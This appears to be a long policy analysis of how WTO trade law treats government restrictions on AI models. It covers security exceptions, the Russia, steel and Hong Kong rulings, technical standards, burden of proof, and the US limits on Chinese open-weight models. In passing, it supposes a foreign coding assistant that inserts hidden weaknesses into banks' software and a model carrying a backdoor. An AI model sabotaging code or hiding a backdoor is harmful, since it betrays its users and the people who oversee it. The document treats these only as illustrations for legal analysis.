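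- nuclear materials
- trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment
- war "or other emergency in international relations"

GATS Article XIV bis is almost the same as GATT Article XXI, except that its military heading covers services supplied to armed forces. If a government meets the conditions, the exception overrides every other duty in the agreement, so the government may ban one country's products and admit identical ones from another.

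Under the general exceptions, a panel decides whether a measure is necessary. The words "it considers" in the security exceptions leave that judgment to the government, so a panel does not look for less restrictive alternatives. The security exceptions also have no chapeau forbidding unjustifiable discrimination and disguised restrictions. A rule against discrimination would make little sense in a war, when a government wants to treat an enemy's goods differently from an ally's.

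The drafters still worried about abuse. Weiler and colleagues reprint part of the 1947 negotiations, in which an American delegate said the exception must not be so tight that it prohibited real security measures, or so broad that countries could adopt commercial measures "under the guise of security". The drafters relied on the list of headings to strike this balance.

The TBT Agreement has no security exception, so even a technical rule meant to protect national security has to pass its necessity test. Whether the GATT's security exception can excuse a breach of the TBT Agreement is unsettled. Hong Kong argued in a recent dispute that it cannot, the United States disagreed, and the panel decided the case without ruling on the point. The answer could matter a good deal for AI built into cars and medical devices.

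### Two readings

The United States holds that a government's own judgment is final. USTR's *U.S. Oral Opening Statement* (2022) in the Hong Kong dispute calls the exception entirely "self-judging", and USTR added in a summary filed three months later that WTO members never agreed to legal review of such decisions. On this reading, the words "it considers" apply to the headings as well as to necessity, so a panel has to accept that an emergency exists if the government considers that it does.

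Panels have rejected the American reading because, if each government could decide for itself whether it met the headings, the headings would limit nothing, and any country could escape any trade promise by mentioning security. The reading does have some practical appeal, since three trade experts are badly placed to second-guess an intelligence agency, and another part of Article XXI lets governments withhold secret information from them.

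### Russia's transit restrictions

From 2016, Russia barred trucks and trains carrying Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan from entering directly from Ukraine. They had to go through Belarus and meet extra requirements for seals and registration cards, and Russia banned the transit of some goods altogether. When Ukraine complained, Russia argued that the WTO panel had no power to review its security measures, and did not try to show that it had followed the ordinary rules. The WTO's *Russia* (2019) report was the first ruling to interpret Article XXI.

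The panel first asked whether there was an emergency in international relations, which it treated as a question of objective fact. It defined one as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability in or around a country. Political and economic disputes do not count unless they also affect defense or public order. Russia described its emergency only through a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighboring country, refugees and sanctions, saying it could not disclose more. The panel accepted this because the situation was public knowledge. By December 2016 the UN General Assembly had recognized that it involved armed conflict.

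The panel held that a government may generally define its own essential security interests, but that good faith bars it from relabeling ordinary trade interests as security. The government must describe the interests well enough to show that they are genuine, and the further the emergency is from war, the more specific the description must be. Russia's description was vague, but the panel found it "minimally satisfactory" for a conflict so close to war.

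Finally, the panel asked whether the restrictions were "so remote from, or unrelated to" the emergency that Russia could not plausibly have adopted them for security. It readily found that they were not, because they applied to goods crossing the border between the two countries. Since Russia had met these conditions, it alone could decide whether the restrictions were necessary, and the panel did not ask whether inspections would have worked as well.

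Russia won, although *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an article on the case, finds "obvious economic motivations" for the restrictions. The panel linked the emergency to Ukraine's decision to seek economic integration with the European Union instead of with Russia. A plausibility test can't rule out an economic motive because it checks only whether a security motive is believable, so a government with both motives will usually pass.

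A government can still fail this test. Saudi Arabia cut its ties with Qatar in 2017 and later refused to prosecute a pirate service that was stealing a Qatari sports channel's broadcasts. In 2020 a panel accepted that there was an emergency and that Saudi Arabia might plausibly keep the channel from hiring Saudi lawyers as part of ending contact with Qatar. But it saw no connection between Saudi security and letting the pirates go unpunished.

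### American steel tariffs and Hong Kong labels

In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminum. Raja (2022), in *Trade*, summarizes the Commerce Department's argument that imports threatened national security by "weakening our internal economy". The department said the armed forces and critical infrastructure needed domestic steel, but much of its evidence concerned the industry's welfare, including low prices, mill closures and falling employment. It recommended limiting imports enough for American steelmakers to use about 80 percent of their capacity.

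China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each complained to the WTO about the US Section 232 tariffs. According to Johnson, in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, the United States argued that the world's oversupply of steel was an emergency in international relations. WTO panels rejected this argument in December 2022 (WTO, 2022), so they never had to decide whether the United States had acted in good faith, even though the Commerce Department's reasoning came close to relabeling a trade interest as a security interest.

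The Hong Kong case ended the same way. After China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, the United States required goods made there to carry the label "China". It argued that the loss of freedom and democracy in Hong Kong threatened its essential security interests. The WTO panel compared the English text of Article XXI with the French and Spanish versions, which refer to grave international tension. It concluded that an emergency must be of "the utmost gravity", amounting to a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations. Many governments had condemned events in Hong Kong, and some had suspended extradition treaties. But the United States still cooperated with Hong Kong on taxation and air services, and trade continued largely as before.

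*United States—Origin Marking Requirement* (Chaisse and Olaoye, 2023) argues that the panel set the threshold so high that the United States probably could not have met it even with better evidence. Under that threshold, a government weakens its defense if it restricts one dangerous product and leaves other trade alone, because the remaining trade shows that relations have not broken down. Cutting off nearly all trade would make its defense stronger. The necessity test, by contrast, favors the narrower measure.

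The United States rejected all these rulings. In response to the steel reports, USTR (2022) said that WTO panels cannot review national security and that the tariffs would stay. It said the government was protecting security "by ensuring the long-term viability" of the steel and aluminum industries. A spokesman said the United States would keep the Hong Kong labels, according to The Star's *WTO rules for Hong Kong in its trade dispute with US* (2022). In January 2023 the government appealed to the Appellate Body, whose vacancies it had refused to fill, and the rulings have had no legal force since.

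### Choosing the label

These cases matter for AI because a government can often describe the same restriction in several ways. Suppose it forbids banks to use a coding assistant from a rival country because it fears the assistant will insert hidden weaknesses into their software. If it calls the ban a safety or cybersecurity rule, it has to defend it under the general exceptions, but it can try the looser security exception if it calls the ban a national security measure.

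Officials already give different security reasons for restrictions. The EU described its plan to exclude high-risk suppliers as a cybersecurity measure, and the US Commerce Department cited foreign military intelligence when it required licenses for Anthropic's models. Governments also make security claims about Chinese models.

A government can use the security exception only if its measure fits one of the exception's headings. The military heading in GATS would cover a refusal to run AI services for a foreign army, but probably not a ban on a chatbot that ordinary people use. For most AI restrictions, a government would have to point to an emergency, and the Hong Kong panel thought that even quite serious political tension is usually not one. A peacetime restriction on AI may therefore be harder to defend legally as a security measure than as a safety measure. The security label is still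 attractive because some governments deny that anyone may review its use.

#### The bans on Chinese apps

China has complained at the WTO about this kind of label. In June 2020 India banned TikTok, WeChat and dozens of other Chinese apps after its soldiers clashed with Chinese troops on their Himalayan border. India said the apps were secretly sending users' data to servers abroad. The United States then issued orders against TikTok and WeChat, arguing that the Chinese Communist Party could use the data to track federal employees and blackmail people. Bermingham reports in *TikTok, WeChat bans by US and India broke WTO rules, China says* that China told the WTO's services council that both countries' measures were "clearly inconsistent with WTO rules". Shang and Du note in *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* that a Chinese embassy spokesperson had already accused India of abusing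 the national security exceptions.

India's defense would be fairly strong under the approach in Russia's case. Indian and Chinese soldiers had just fought, and a government could plausibly want to keep data about its citizens from its opponent. The continuing trade between the two countries would count against India under the Hong Kong ruling, but a border clash is much closer to war than a dispute over democracy is. The United States would have more trouble, because it issued its orders within weeks of the executive order on Hong Kong, and the panel that examined that period found that American relations with China had not come close to breaking down.

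Yet the two governments feared much the same thing, and better diplomatic relations do not make an app safer. The emergency requirement is a poor test for AI because it measures how bad relations are rather than how dangerous a product is. A government might spy through a popular model during years of apparently normal relations.

The American plan also had a commercial side, because the Trump administration wanted to force the sale of TikTok to an American buyer. A sale might well have removed the danger of Chinese control, but a Japanese or British buyer could have done that too, so the danger alone doesn't explain the preference for an American one.

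China complained in the council but did not start a formal dispute over the bans. Experts told the South China Morning Post that a formal dispute would probably lead to a countersuit over the foreign apps and websites China blocks.

### Security at a price

The commercial terms a government attaches to a security measure are further evidence about the measure's purpose. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department made it easier to sell some advanced AI chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that the department used to presume it would refuse licenses for chips such as Nvidia's H200, but would now consider each application separately. The next day President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the United States on their way to customers elsewhere.

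An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China, so chips made abroad first have to pass through American customs, where the tariff applies. Trump had announced in December that 25 percent of the sales would be "paid to" the United States.

Several of the licensing conditions address the risk that China's armed forces might use the chips. For example, exporters must confirm that no prohibited user will have remote access, and must submit the customer's procedures for preventing it. Other conditions protect American customers. An exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order, and the total computing power it sends to China must be less than half of what it ships to customers in the United States. The second condition could also serve security, because a government worried about a military rival has reason to care which country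 has more computing power.

The tariff is harder to explain as a security measure, because paying a 25 percent duty on a chip doesn't make it less useful to an army. The higher price might discourage some Chinese buyers, but the tariff also applies to chips going to allied countries through the United States. Chips for American data centers, startups and public agencies are exempt.

The government says it adopted the new licensing policy because reviewing sales individually lets it stop dangerous ones without banning less risky ones. It still expects to refuse most sales connected with military or intelligence work. The tariff's exemptions are meant to strengthen the American technology supply chain, an industrial aim that a government could also connect to security, as the Commerce Department did with steel.

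A government can charge for a license and still believe the danger is real, just as it can tax alcohol and sincerely restrict who may buy it. But a government that allows chip sales for a fee has accepted some risk that the chips will reach a military. Many members of Congress thought the U.S. government was accepting too much risk. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that private Chinese companies buy chips for uses that ultimately help the military.

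Mast criticizes the government for giving up security for commercial reasons, which is almost the reverse of disguised protectionism. The rule also restricts foreign customers instead of foreign suppliers. It could still shelter American AI developers, because they compete with those customers and get the chips first. In response, China's customs service reportedly stopped clearing H200 chips, and officials told companies not to buy them unless necessary. This could protect China from depending on an unreliable supplier, protect Chinese chip makers from competition, or both.

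A later American draft went further. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments*, which relies on reporting by Reuters, describes licensing rules that would have become stricter as orders grew:

- Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received quick approval.
- Buyers of more would have needed advance permission and had to disclose how they used the chips and admit American inspectors.
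- An organization with 200,000 or more in one country would probably have needed security assurances from its government, and would have had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States.

The Commerce Department considered modeling the rules on its arrangements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which reportedly had to match each dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home with a dollar in the United States. A company building a $10 billion data center in Europe on those terms would have had to spend another $10 billion on an American one.

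Unlike an investment in Texas, inspections would help show whether a buyer was passing chips to an enemy. A defender of the draft could reply that a buyer with billions of dollars in the United States has more to lose by breaking its promises, and that keeping much of the world's computing power on American soil is itself a security goal. The first argument would be more convincing if the money were a deposit that the buyer forfeited for cheating. The second is harder to separate from industrial policy. The draft was part of an effort both to reinforce American dominance in AI and to limit adversaries' access.

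The department withdrew the draft in March. An American official said it never got past an early stage, so the draft is only weak evidence of what the government wanted.

### Is there a middle course?

Few governments would let a trade panel decide whether they are in danger, but if each government could decide entirely for itself, it could avoid the other tests by invoking national security. The United States wants WTO members to settle the matter by adopting an authoritative interpretation of Article XXI, according to the law firm Wiley's *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*. That would require a three-quarters majority, which seems unlikely while members disagree so much about what the article means.

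Alternatively, a panel could review only good faith. It would drop the emergency requirement and ask whether the government could honestly have believed that its measure protected security. This might work as the EU suggested in Russia's case, although the EU wanted to keep the emergency requirement too. The EU said that a government should explain why it considered its measure necessary, and that a panel should check whether the explanation was plausible and whether the government had properly considered other countries' interests. China, also a third party in the case, supported good-faith review too but urged "extreme caution".

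A good-faith test would suit AI better in one way, because a government could act against a model that spies on its users without pretending that international relations had collapsed. It might also catch the most obvious abuses. The steel tariffs would have been vulnerable because the Commerce Department wrote so much about the industry's profits, and a tariff on chips bound for allies would be vulnerable too. But panels would lose the only requirement that has defeated security claims by the United States. A careful government could probably pass the test by keeping its industry ministry out of the discussion, and it could withhold the intelligence that would show whether its fears were reasonable.

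Requiring compensation would avoid the need to judge a government's motive. Lester and Zhu proposed this kind of "rebalancing" in a 2019 article that Shang and Du cite. A government could restrict trade for security without justifying itself, but it would have to make up for the trade that other countries lost. If a ban on a foreign AI service cost its developers $200 million a year, the government could lower its tariffs on other goods from their country until trade had grown by about that much. Otherwise, the developers' government could impose trade barriers of equal value.

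Under the present rules, countries cannot safely retaliate on their own when another government invokes national security. China answered the American steel tariffs with tariffs of its own, and CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* notes that the United States won the resulting case after losing the four cases about its own measures.

Compensation is attractive because a government with a real fear would probably provide it, while one that only wanted to help a domestic developer would have to hurt other domestic industries to do so. But sincere governments would owe as much as insincere ones. India would have had to compensate China soon after their soldiers fought, which no Indian government could have defended to voters. A rich country could also compensate for more pretextual restrictions than a poor one could. And the loss would be hard to measure for AI, because a model's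 sales may double or vanish within a year and some developers give their models away.

Compensation therefore seems better suited to restrictions that last. A government could act at once on a good-faith explanation and start owing compensation only if the restriction was still in force after, say, two years. By then it should know whether the danger was real, and domestic developers would have had time to get used to the protection.

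## Notification, common standards and dispute panels

For the tests in trade law to have any effect, exporters have to learn about a rule so they can object to it, and someone has to decide whether the objection is right. WTO members do most of this work in committees, long before anyone starts a dispute.

### Publishing a rule in draft

Under the TBT Agreement, a government must notify other members of any planned technical rule that could significantly affect trade and doesn't follow an international standard. It must give notice while it can still change the draft, and it must state the rule's purpose and take written comments into account. The TBT Committee, where members oversee the agreement, recommends allowing at least 60 days for comments. Once the rule is final, exporters should normally get at least six months to adapt. The United States also lost on this point in the clove cigarette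 case, because its ban took effect after three months.

In an emergency, a government can act first and notify immediately afterwards. If a regulator found that attackers could take over a surgical robot, it could suspend sales the next day. It would still have to explain the suspension and discuss other countries' comments.

Notification also helps reveal a rule's purpose, because a government has to state one before it knows who will complain. When the EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021, it listed health and safety, consumer protection, prevention of deception, quality and harmonization as its objectives. If the EU later defended a provision on some other ground, a complaining government could ask why the notification never mentioned it.

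Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, estimates that members had notified about 500 measures on digital products by July 2024. These include measures on drones, 5G equipment, connected devices and medical software, so only some concern AI itself. Kenya notified a code of practice for AI under the customs heading for electrical machinery, while the EU used a code for information technology. Governments seem to be notifying AI rules without first settling whether AI is a good.

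Rules on services get much less early scrutiny than rules on goods. GATS requires governments to report new laws only once a year, after adopting them, and only if they significantly affect services the government has agreed to open. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) counts 811 such notifications by July 2025, 90 of them on digital regulation. Members had made over 61,000 notifications under the TBT Agreement, which covers goods, by the end of that year. A government that treats its chatbot rule purely as a regulation of services can therefore avoid most questions until the rule is in force.

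### Raising a concern

A member that objects to another's rule can raise a specific trade concern in a committee. Other members may support the concern, and the responding government answers it, but nobody issues a ruling. The TBT Committee discussed 79 concerns in four days in November 2026, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026).

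Few of these concerns are about AI safety. The WTO counts 38 concerns about "AI-related goods" in the TBT Committee, but these are goods such as chips and the metals used to make them. Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, found 47 concerns about what digital products do, as of the summer of 2025. More than half dated from 2020 or later, and all but one involved China, the EU or the United States.

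China raised a concern about the draft AI Act in March 2022. It asked the EU to narrow the definition of an AI system and to drop a provision giving regulators access to source code, and later questioned the testing procedures and the size of the fines. The EU replied that its definition followed the one used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and that regulators would need to give reasons before seeing any code. China stopped asking for a new definition, and the final one remained broad. Lachmann concludes that the EU used the discussion to explain its law rather than to take advice on it.

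The final Act moved slightly closer to China's position on source code, which regulators may now demand only if tests and documents have proved insufficient. But European companies also had reason to want that change, and nothing shows that China's complaint caused it.

Other concerns had clearer results. China abandoned a draft rule on insurance companies' computer systems. India repeatedly postponed telecommunications rules after members raised concerns about them 30 times in ten years, and Lachmann thinks this pressure may have contributed to the delays. India had first argued that the TBT Agreement did not cover the rules because they concerned national security, but the United States disagreed.

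More often, the discussion resolves nothing. By November 2025 members had raised China's encryption law 27 times in eight years, and at one meeting in 2018 both sides mostly referred back to what they had said at the previous meeting. No digital concern is officially recorded as resolved, but the TBT Committee has recorded an outcome for only 25 of nearly 900 concerns of any kind, so the missing records don't show that none were resolved. The Council for Trade in Goods has started asking its members for outcomes, and they report that 35 percent of its 241 concerns were at least partly resolved, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026). Concerns about AI laws will probably be resolved less often, because governments have usually spent years on these laws and present them as major achievements.

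### Sardines and international standards

Following an international standard can make a government's rule much easier to defend. The TBT Agreement requires governments to base their technical rules on relevant international standards, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for their aim. Under Article 2.5, a panel presumes that a rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it pursues an aim the agreement names, such as safety, and is in accordance with a relevant international standard. The complaining government may try to rebut this presumption.

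The presumption is harder to get than it looks. Azevedo explains that the panel in the plain packaging case required the government claiming the presumption to prove that it meets the conditions. The panel also found that a measure "in accordance with" a standard must match it more closely than a measure based on one. Australia relied on guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, but the panel decided that these were not a standard.

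The leading case on departing from a standard, *EC – Sardines*, concerned a 1989 European regulation that let companies sell only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, as preserved sardines. Fishermen catch it mainly around Europe. Peru canned a related Pacific species and wanted to call it sardines too. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, allowed this if the label added a country, region or species, as in "Pacific sardines".

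In 2002 the Appellate Body held that Europe had not based its rule on the Codex standard, since the rule prohibited what the standard allowed. Europe argued that its shoppers expected one particular fish when they read "sardines". The panel had put the burden of proof on Europe, but the Appellate Body required Peru to prove that the standard would work. Peru still won, because shoppers could tell what was in the can from a label such as "Pacific sardines", and the evidence did not show that Europeans used "sardines" for only one species. Europe changed its rule the following year.

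The European regulation was older than the WTO, but the duty to use international standards still applied to it. A government that writes an AI rule today may therefore have to revise it when a good international standard appears.

#### Codex and the AI standards

AI has nothing like Codex yet. Nearly every country belongs to Codex, and the SPS Agreement names it as the source of food standards. Independent scientists assess a chemical first, and the resulting standard is often a number, such as the milligrams of a pesticide allowed in a kilogram of apples. A panel can easily check whether a national limit is stricter than that number.

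Most international work on AI standards takes place in a joint committee of the standards organizations ISO and IEC. The committee had published 37 standards by August 2025 and was working on 47 more. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organization should manage its AI systems, and outside auditors can certify that it does so. The standard does not specify how much a model may help someone with a pathogen, or how many attacks a filter must withstand. Azevedo points out that such standards are largely guidelines and leave governments a lot of discretion.

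This weakens both sides in a dispute. A government can hardly claim that its ban on a model follows a standard about management, and a complaining government can't show that the ban departs from one. The TBT Agreement also has no list of recognized standards bodies, so a country can look for one that suits it. China has more influence in the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, than in bodies where companies lead the work. Few countries in Africa, Latin America or South Asia take part in the ISO and IEC committee.

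Codex standards can still be political. In 1995 Codex members approved standards allowing growth hormones in cattle by 33 votes to 29, and the United States then cited those standards against Europe. A standard adopted by such a narrow vote is weak evidence that the countries rejecting it are protectionist. If governments voted on how much risk to allow from AI models, the result could easily be as close.

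#### Europe's common specifications

The EU's AI Act relies on technical standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private European organizations, and regulators presume that a developer who follows them complies with the Act. If the standards come late or protect fundamental rights too weakly, the European Commission may write "common specifications" with the same effect. A developer can use another method but must justify it as at least equivalent.

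The standards came late, which was one reason the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. Supporters of common specifications say a public authority cannot let private committees delay a law indefinitely. They also doubt that engineers from large companies should decide how much bias is acceptable in software that screens job applicants.

Opponents of specifications drafted by the European Commission argue that officials know less about the technology than the engineers who write standards. Foreign experts can contribute to an ISO standard through their national standards bodies, but they have no comparable role when the Commission drafts a specification. If the specification differs from the ISO standard, a developer in Korea may have to test the same product twice.

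The objection about double testing is the strongest, but it applies equally to a European standard that differs from the international one. A private committee full of domestic manufacturers could also exclude foreigners more effectively than officials could. The Act requires the Commission to repeal a specification once it has accepted a European standard on the same subject, so the specification is at least meant to be temporary. The Commission would look protectionist if it ignored an international standard that worked, or did not let other WTO members comment on its drafts.

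### Who has to prove what

If talks fail and a dispute goes to a panel, the result may depend on who has to prove what. The party with the burden of proof must first present enough evidence to win if the other side did not respond. The other side must then rebut that evidence. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden loses.

| What someone must prove | Who must prove it |
|---|---|
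| The rule treats a country's products worse than similar ones | Complaining government |
| The rule departs from an international standard that would work (TBT) | Complaining government |
| The rule follows a standard closely enough for the presumption (TBT) | Defending government |
| A less restrictive alternative would work (TBT) | Complaining government |
| The rule is necessary under the general exceptions | Defending government, once the other side has named alternatives |
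| The rule satisfies the chapeau | Defending government |

The same AI ban could therefore survive as a technical rule on goods and fail as a restriction on services, on identical evidence.

A panel can ask any government for information and hold a refusal against it, as the Appellate Body confirmed in a 1999 dispute over Canadian aircraft subsidies. This works well when the defending government has the evidence. With AI, the developer often has the best evidence, and its own government is usually the one complaining. That government would have to persuade the developer to open its records, or explain why it had not done so.

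#### Two kinds of mistake

Panels can mistakenly uphold a protectionist rule or reject a rule that people need. Shifting the burden of proof makes one mistake less likely and the other more likely.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that panels hear 100 disputes about AI rules. Eighty of the rules provide real safety and 20 are protectionist, but the evidence is often unclear. Each protectionist rule that survives costs the world $1 billion. The table shows the results if losing a safety rule costs $100 million, as it might for a rule against misleading advice, and if it costs $10 billion, as it would for a rule that prevents a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe.

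| Who bears the burden | Protectionist rules upheld | Safety rules rejected | Total cost, ordinary risk | Total cost, catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaining government | 10 of 20 | 4 of 80 | $10.4 billion | $50 billion |
| Defending government | 2 of 20 | 24 of 80 | $4.4 billion | $242 billion |

For the ordinary risk, the defending government should bear the burden of proof. Panels then reject 20 additional useful rules, but each is worth so little that catching 8 additional protectionist rules outweighs the loss. For the catastrophic risk, the complaining government should bear the burden. The two arrangements cost the same when losing a useful safety rule costs $400 million.

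Governments might respond to a lenient burden by inventing more catastrophic risks to justify protectionist rules. In this example, the number of protectionist rules would have to grow from 20 to about 400 before the lenient burden cost more than the strict one. This large margin depends on the 1-in-1,000 figure, which would come from the government defending the rule. If the rule lowered the chance of catastrophe by less than 1 in 25,000, losing it would cost under $400 million and the strict burden would be better.

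A sensible compromise would be to split the burden of proof. The defending government would first have to show, not merely assert, a specific way the model could contribute to a catastrophe and how much its rule reduces that danger. The complaining government would then have to prove that a filter or other alternative was good enough.

#### Finding neutral experts

Panelists are mostly trade lawyers and diplomats, so in scientific cases they appoint outside experts, usually after consulting both governments. The experts answer written questions about the science and then meet the panel and the parties, but the panel decides the case.

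In the second hormones dispute, the panel appointed two scientists who had helped write the international assessments that Europe was challenging. The Appellate Body ruled in 2008 that this was unfair to Europe because the scientists could hardly be impartial about their own work. The same problem could be severe in AI disputes. Many of the people who know how to test an advanced model have worked for a leading developer, received money from one, or advised the government whose rule is in dispute. A panel might have to choose between experts with conflicts of interest and experts who have never tested such a model.

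### Models change faster than cases

China's case against the American clean-energy bonus took 22 months from the complaint to the panel's report, nearly twice the intended year. The first six months passed before the panel existed. OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5 during those 22 months. The plain packaging dispute took eight years, including the appeal.

The American controls on Anthropic's models ended after 18 days. A government that had complained about them on the first day would still have been in consultations at that point.

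Delay favors a protectionist government because a government that loses a WTO case generally has to change its rule but doesn't have to compensate foreign firms for sales they have already lost. If a country bans a popular foreign model and the case takes two years, local developers get two years of protection, and by then the ban may no longer matter. China dropped part of its case against the United States because the United States had repealed a tax credit for electric cars before the panel finished.

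Dispute panels are better suited to rules that outlast any particular model. The EU's computation threshold and its plan for high-risk suppliers could remain in force for many years, so a ruling in 2029 would still be useful.

### Appealing to nobody

A government that loses a dispute can now postpone the result indefinitely by appealing. The Appellate Body is meant to have seven members, three of whom hear each case. Governments appoint them by consensus, so any one government can block an appointment. The United States began blocking all appointments in 2017, complaining that the Appellate Body invented obligations, went beyond the questions before it and missed its deadlines. Since December 2019, the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear new appeals.

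A panel report has no legal force until the WTO's members adopt it, and they can't adopt it during an appeal. The clean-energy case stopped when the United States appealed the ruling on February 23, 2026, so China cannot obtain permission to retaliate. Indonesia and India have done the same after losing other cases. Naidu observes that how well a government defends its measure hardly matters if it can keep the measure whatever the panel decides.

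Brazil has asked WTO members to promise not to appeal in this way. The EU has gone further and given itself the legal power to retaliate without WTO permission when an opponent blocks a case. That could deter weaker countries, but it lets the EU decide for itself when to retaliate.

In 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and other WTO members created a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Japan and the United Kingdom joined later. When one MPIA member appeals a ruling in a dispute with another, three arbitrators from a standing pool decide the appeal, normally within 90 days, and their award is binding. In 2025 arbitrators used the MPIA to decide an EU complaint about how Chinese courts handle patent disputes, which shows that the EU and China will accept it even for sensitive technology.

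The United States has not joined. China, which has raised most of the digital concerns about EU rules in the TBT Committee, could get a final ruling if it brought a case against the AI Act. But if China or the EU brought a case against an American restriction, the United States could appeal and keep the restriction.

A panel report can still be useful without legal force. Anyone can use the clean-energy panel's published reasoning to judge the next American measure.

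### Who else could judge?

Governments could also discuss AI rules in the committees that many trade agreements set up. Two or three governments can meet quickly and speak more frankly than all 166 WTO members can. But only 2 percent of trade agreements mention AI explicitly, according to the WTO, and those mostly contain promises to cooperate. Committees usually decide by consensus, so the government that wrote the rule can refuse to change it.

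A mediator might help. Azevedo describes an SPS committee procedure that lets two governments ask for a facilitator, who works to deadlines and writes a final report. Copying this for AI rules would take little effort. It could resolve sincere mistakes, since a ministry that just wants a safe product has reason to accept a better test, but a protectionist ministry would decline mediation.

National courts can force a government to act, and they can be fast. American users of WeChat sued over President Trump's August 2020 order against the app, and a federal judge blocked the ban in September, about six weeks after the order and just before the ban took effect. In reasoning very close to a necessity test, she found considerable evidence that China threatened American security but little that a ban on WeChat would help, and she mentioned a narrower alternative, barring the app from government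 devices.

But the WeChat users won on free speech grounds, and courts in many countries would never hear such a case. Judges also tend to defer to their own government on security. In January 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. Foreign developers may reasonably doubt that a court in a rival country will treat them fairly.

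None of these reviewers deals well with secret evidence. WTO panels can protect trade secrets, and in the disputes over Airbus and Boeing they kept the most sensitive documents on secure computers. But each side's approved representatives could still read them, because a panel may not rely on evidence that one party has never seen. A government that found a backdoor in a Chinese model would have to show Chinese officials how it found it. To defend its model, a developer would have to show its safety tests to a government that may be supporting its competitors.

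An independent body of technical experts could examine both sides' evidence without disclosing it. It would answer narrow questions, such as whether a model helps novices make a pathogen or whether a filter would work as well as a ban, and leave legal questions to a panel or court. The WTO's subsidies agreement already created a similar group of five experts. A dispute panel can ask the group whether a subsidy is prohibited and must accept its conclusions, but no panel has ever consulted it.

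A losing government would find it hard to trust such a body's conclusions without seeing the evidence. The body could publish its methods and let each side choose some of its members, but both sides would still need to respect the experts.

Government AI safety institutes have many of the necessary skills. The WTO notes that ten governments formed a network of them in 2024 to align their evaluation methods. But the institutes belong to governments that want their own AI industries to succeed, and China was not among the founders. A body that judged Chinese models without any Chinese members would itself be suspected of protectionism.

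Joint testing could most easily start with open-weight models. Experts from several countries could download the same model, run the same tests and compare results without needing the developer's permission or access to government secrets.

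## The tests applied to limits on Chinese open-weight models

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees had spent seven months on it and questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They warned that the United States was repeating its mistake with the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap products spread through small American phone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to replace them.

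Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees made 12 recommendations. They want the government to support American open-weight models, test Chinese ones systematically and create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

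### What is in force and what is proposed

The main federal limits now in force concern one company, DeepSeek. In an order dated July 24, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they had. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) explains that the order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", and that agencies can request exceptions. The order does not cover national security systems, but the Department of War already bars its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek, as Senator Tom Cotton (2026) noted in a letter to the Commerce Secretary.

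Some members of Congress want to go further. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar says his No Adversarial AI Act would ban every "foreign adversary" model from federal computer systems. MeriTalk reports that a federal council would have to keep a database of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Another bill could lead to sanctions on firms identified as improperly copying American models, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). A bill that advanced in September would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

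The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which relies on Axios's reporting, reports that in August the administration was considering measures that would affect private companies, including a sanctions list, security warnings, and an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on American companies hosting Chinese models. A source close to the government expected something "slower and more durable" than an outright ban.

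| Who would be limited | In force | Proposed or reportedly considered |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | DeepSeek barred from civilian agencies and the Department of War | All models from "foreign adversary" countries barred from federal systems |
| Government contractors | DeepSeek barred for Department of War contractors | Chinese models barred from all federal contract work |
| Private companies | No general ban | Chinese models barred from sensitive infrastructure functions; sanctions, warnings, and liability for hosts |

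Trade law mostly exempts what a government buys for its own use, but the exemption may not cover the tools that contractors choose, and it does not cover private use. The United States would probably invoke national security in any dispute. The tests are therefore mainly useful here for judging the measures, whether or not a trade panel could ever rule on them.

### Security and the price of American models

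The committees' five findings mix security with commerce. One directly concerns the risk to a company using a Chinese model, whose behavior and security may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. Another is that Chinese models are widespread and hard to track. The other three concern the lack of a competitively priced American open-weight model, the copying of American models, and a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent.

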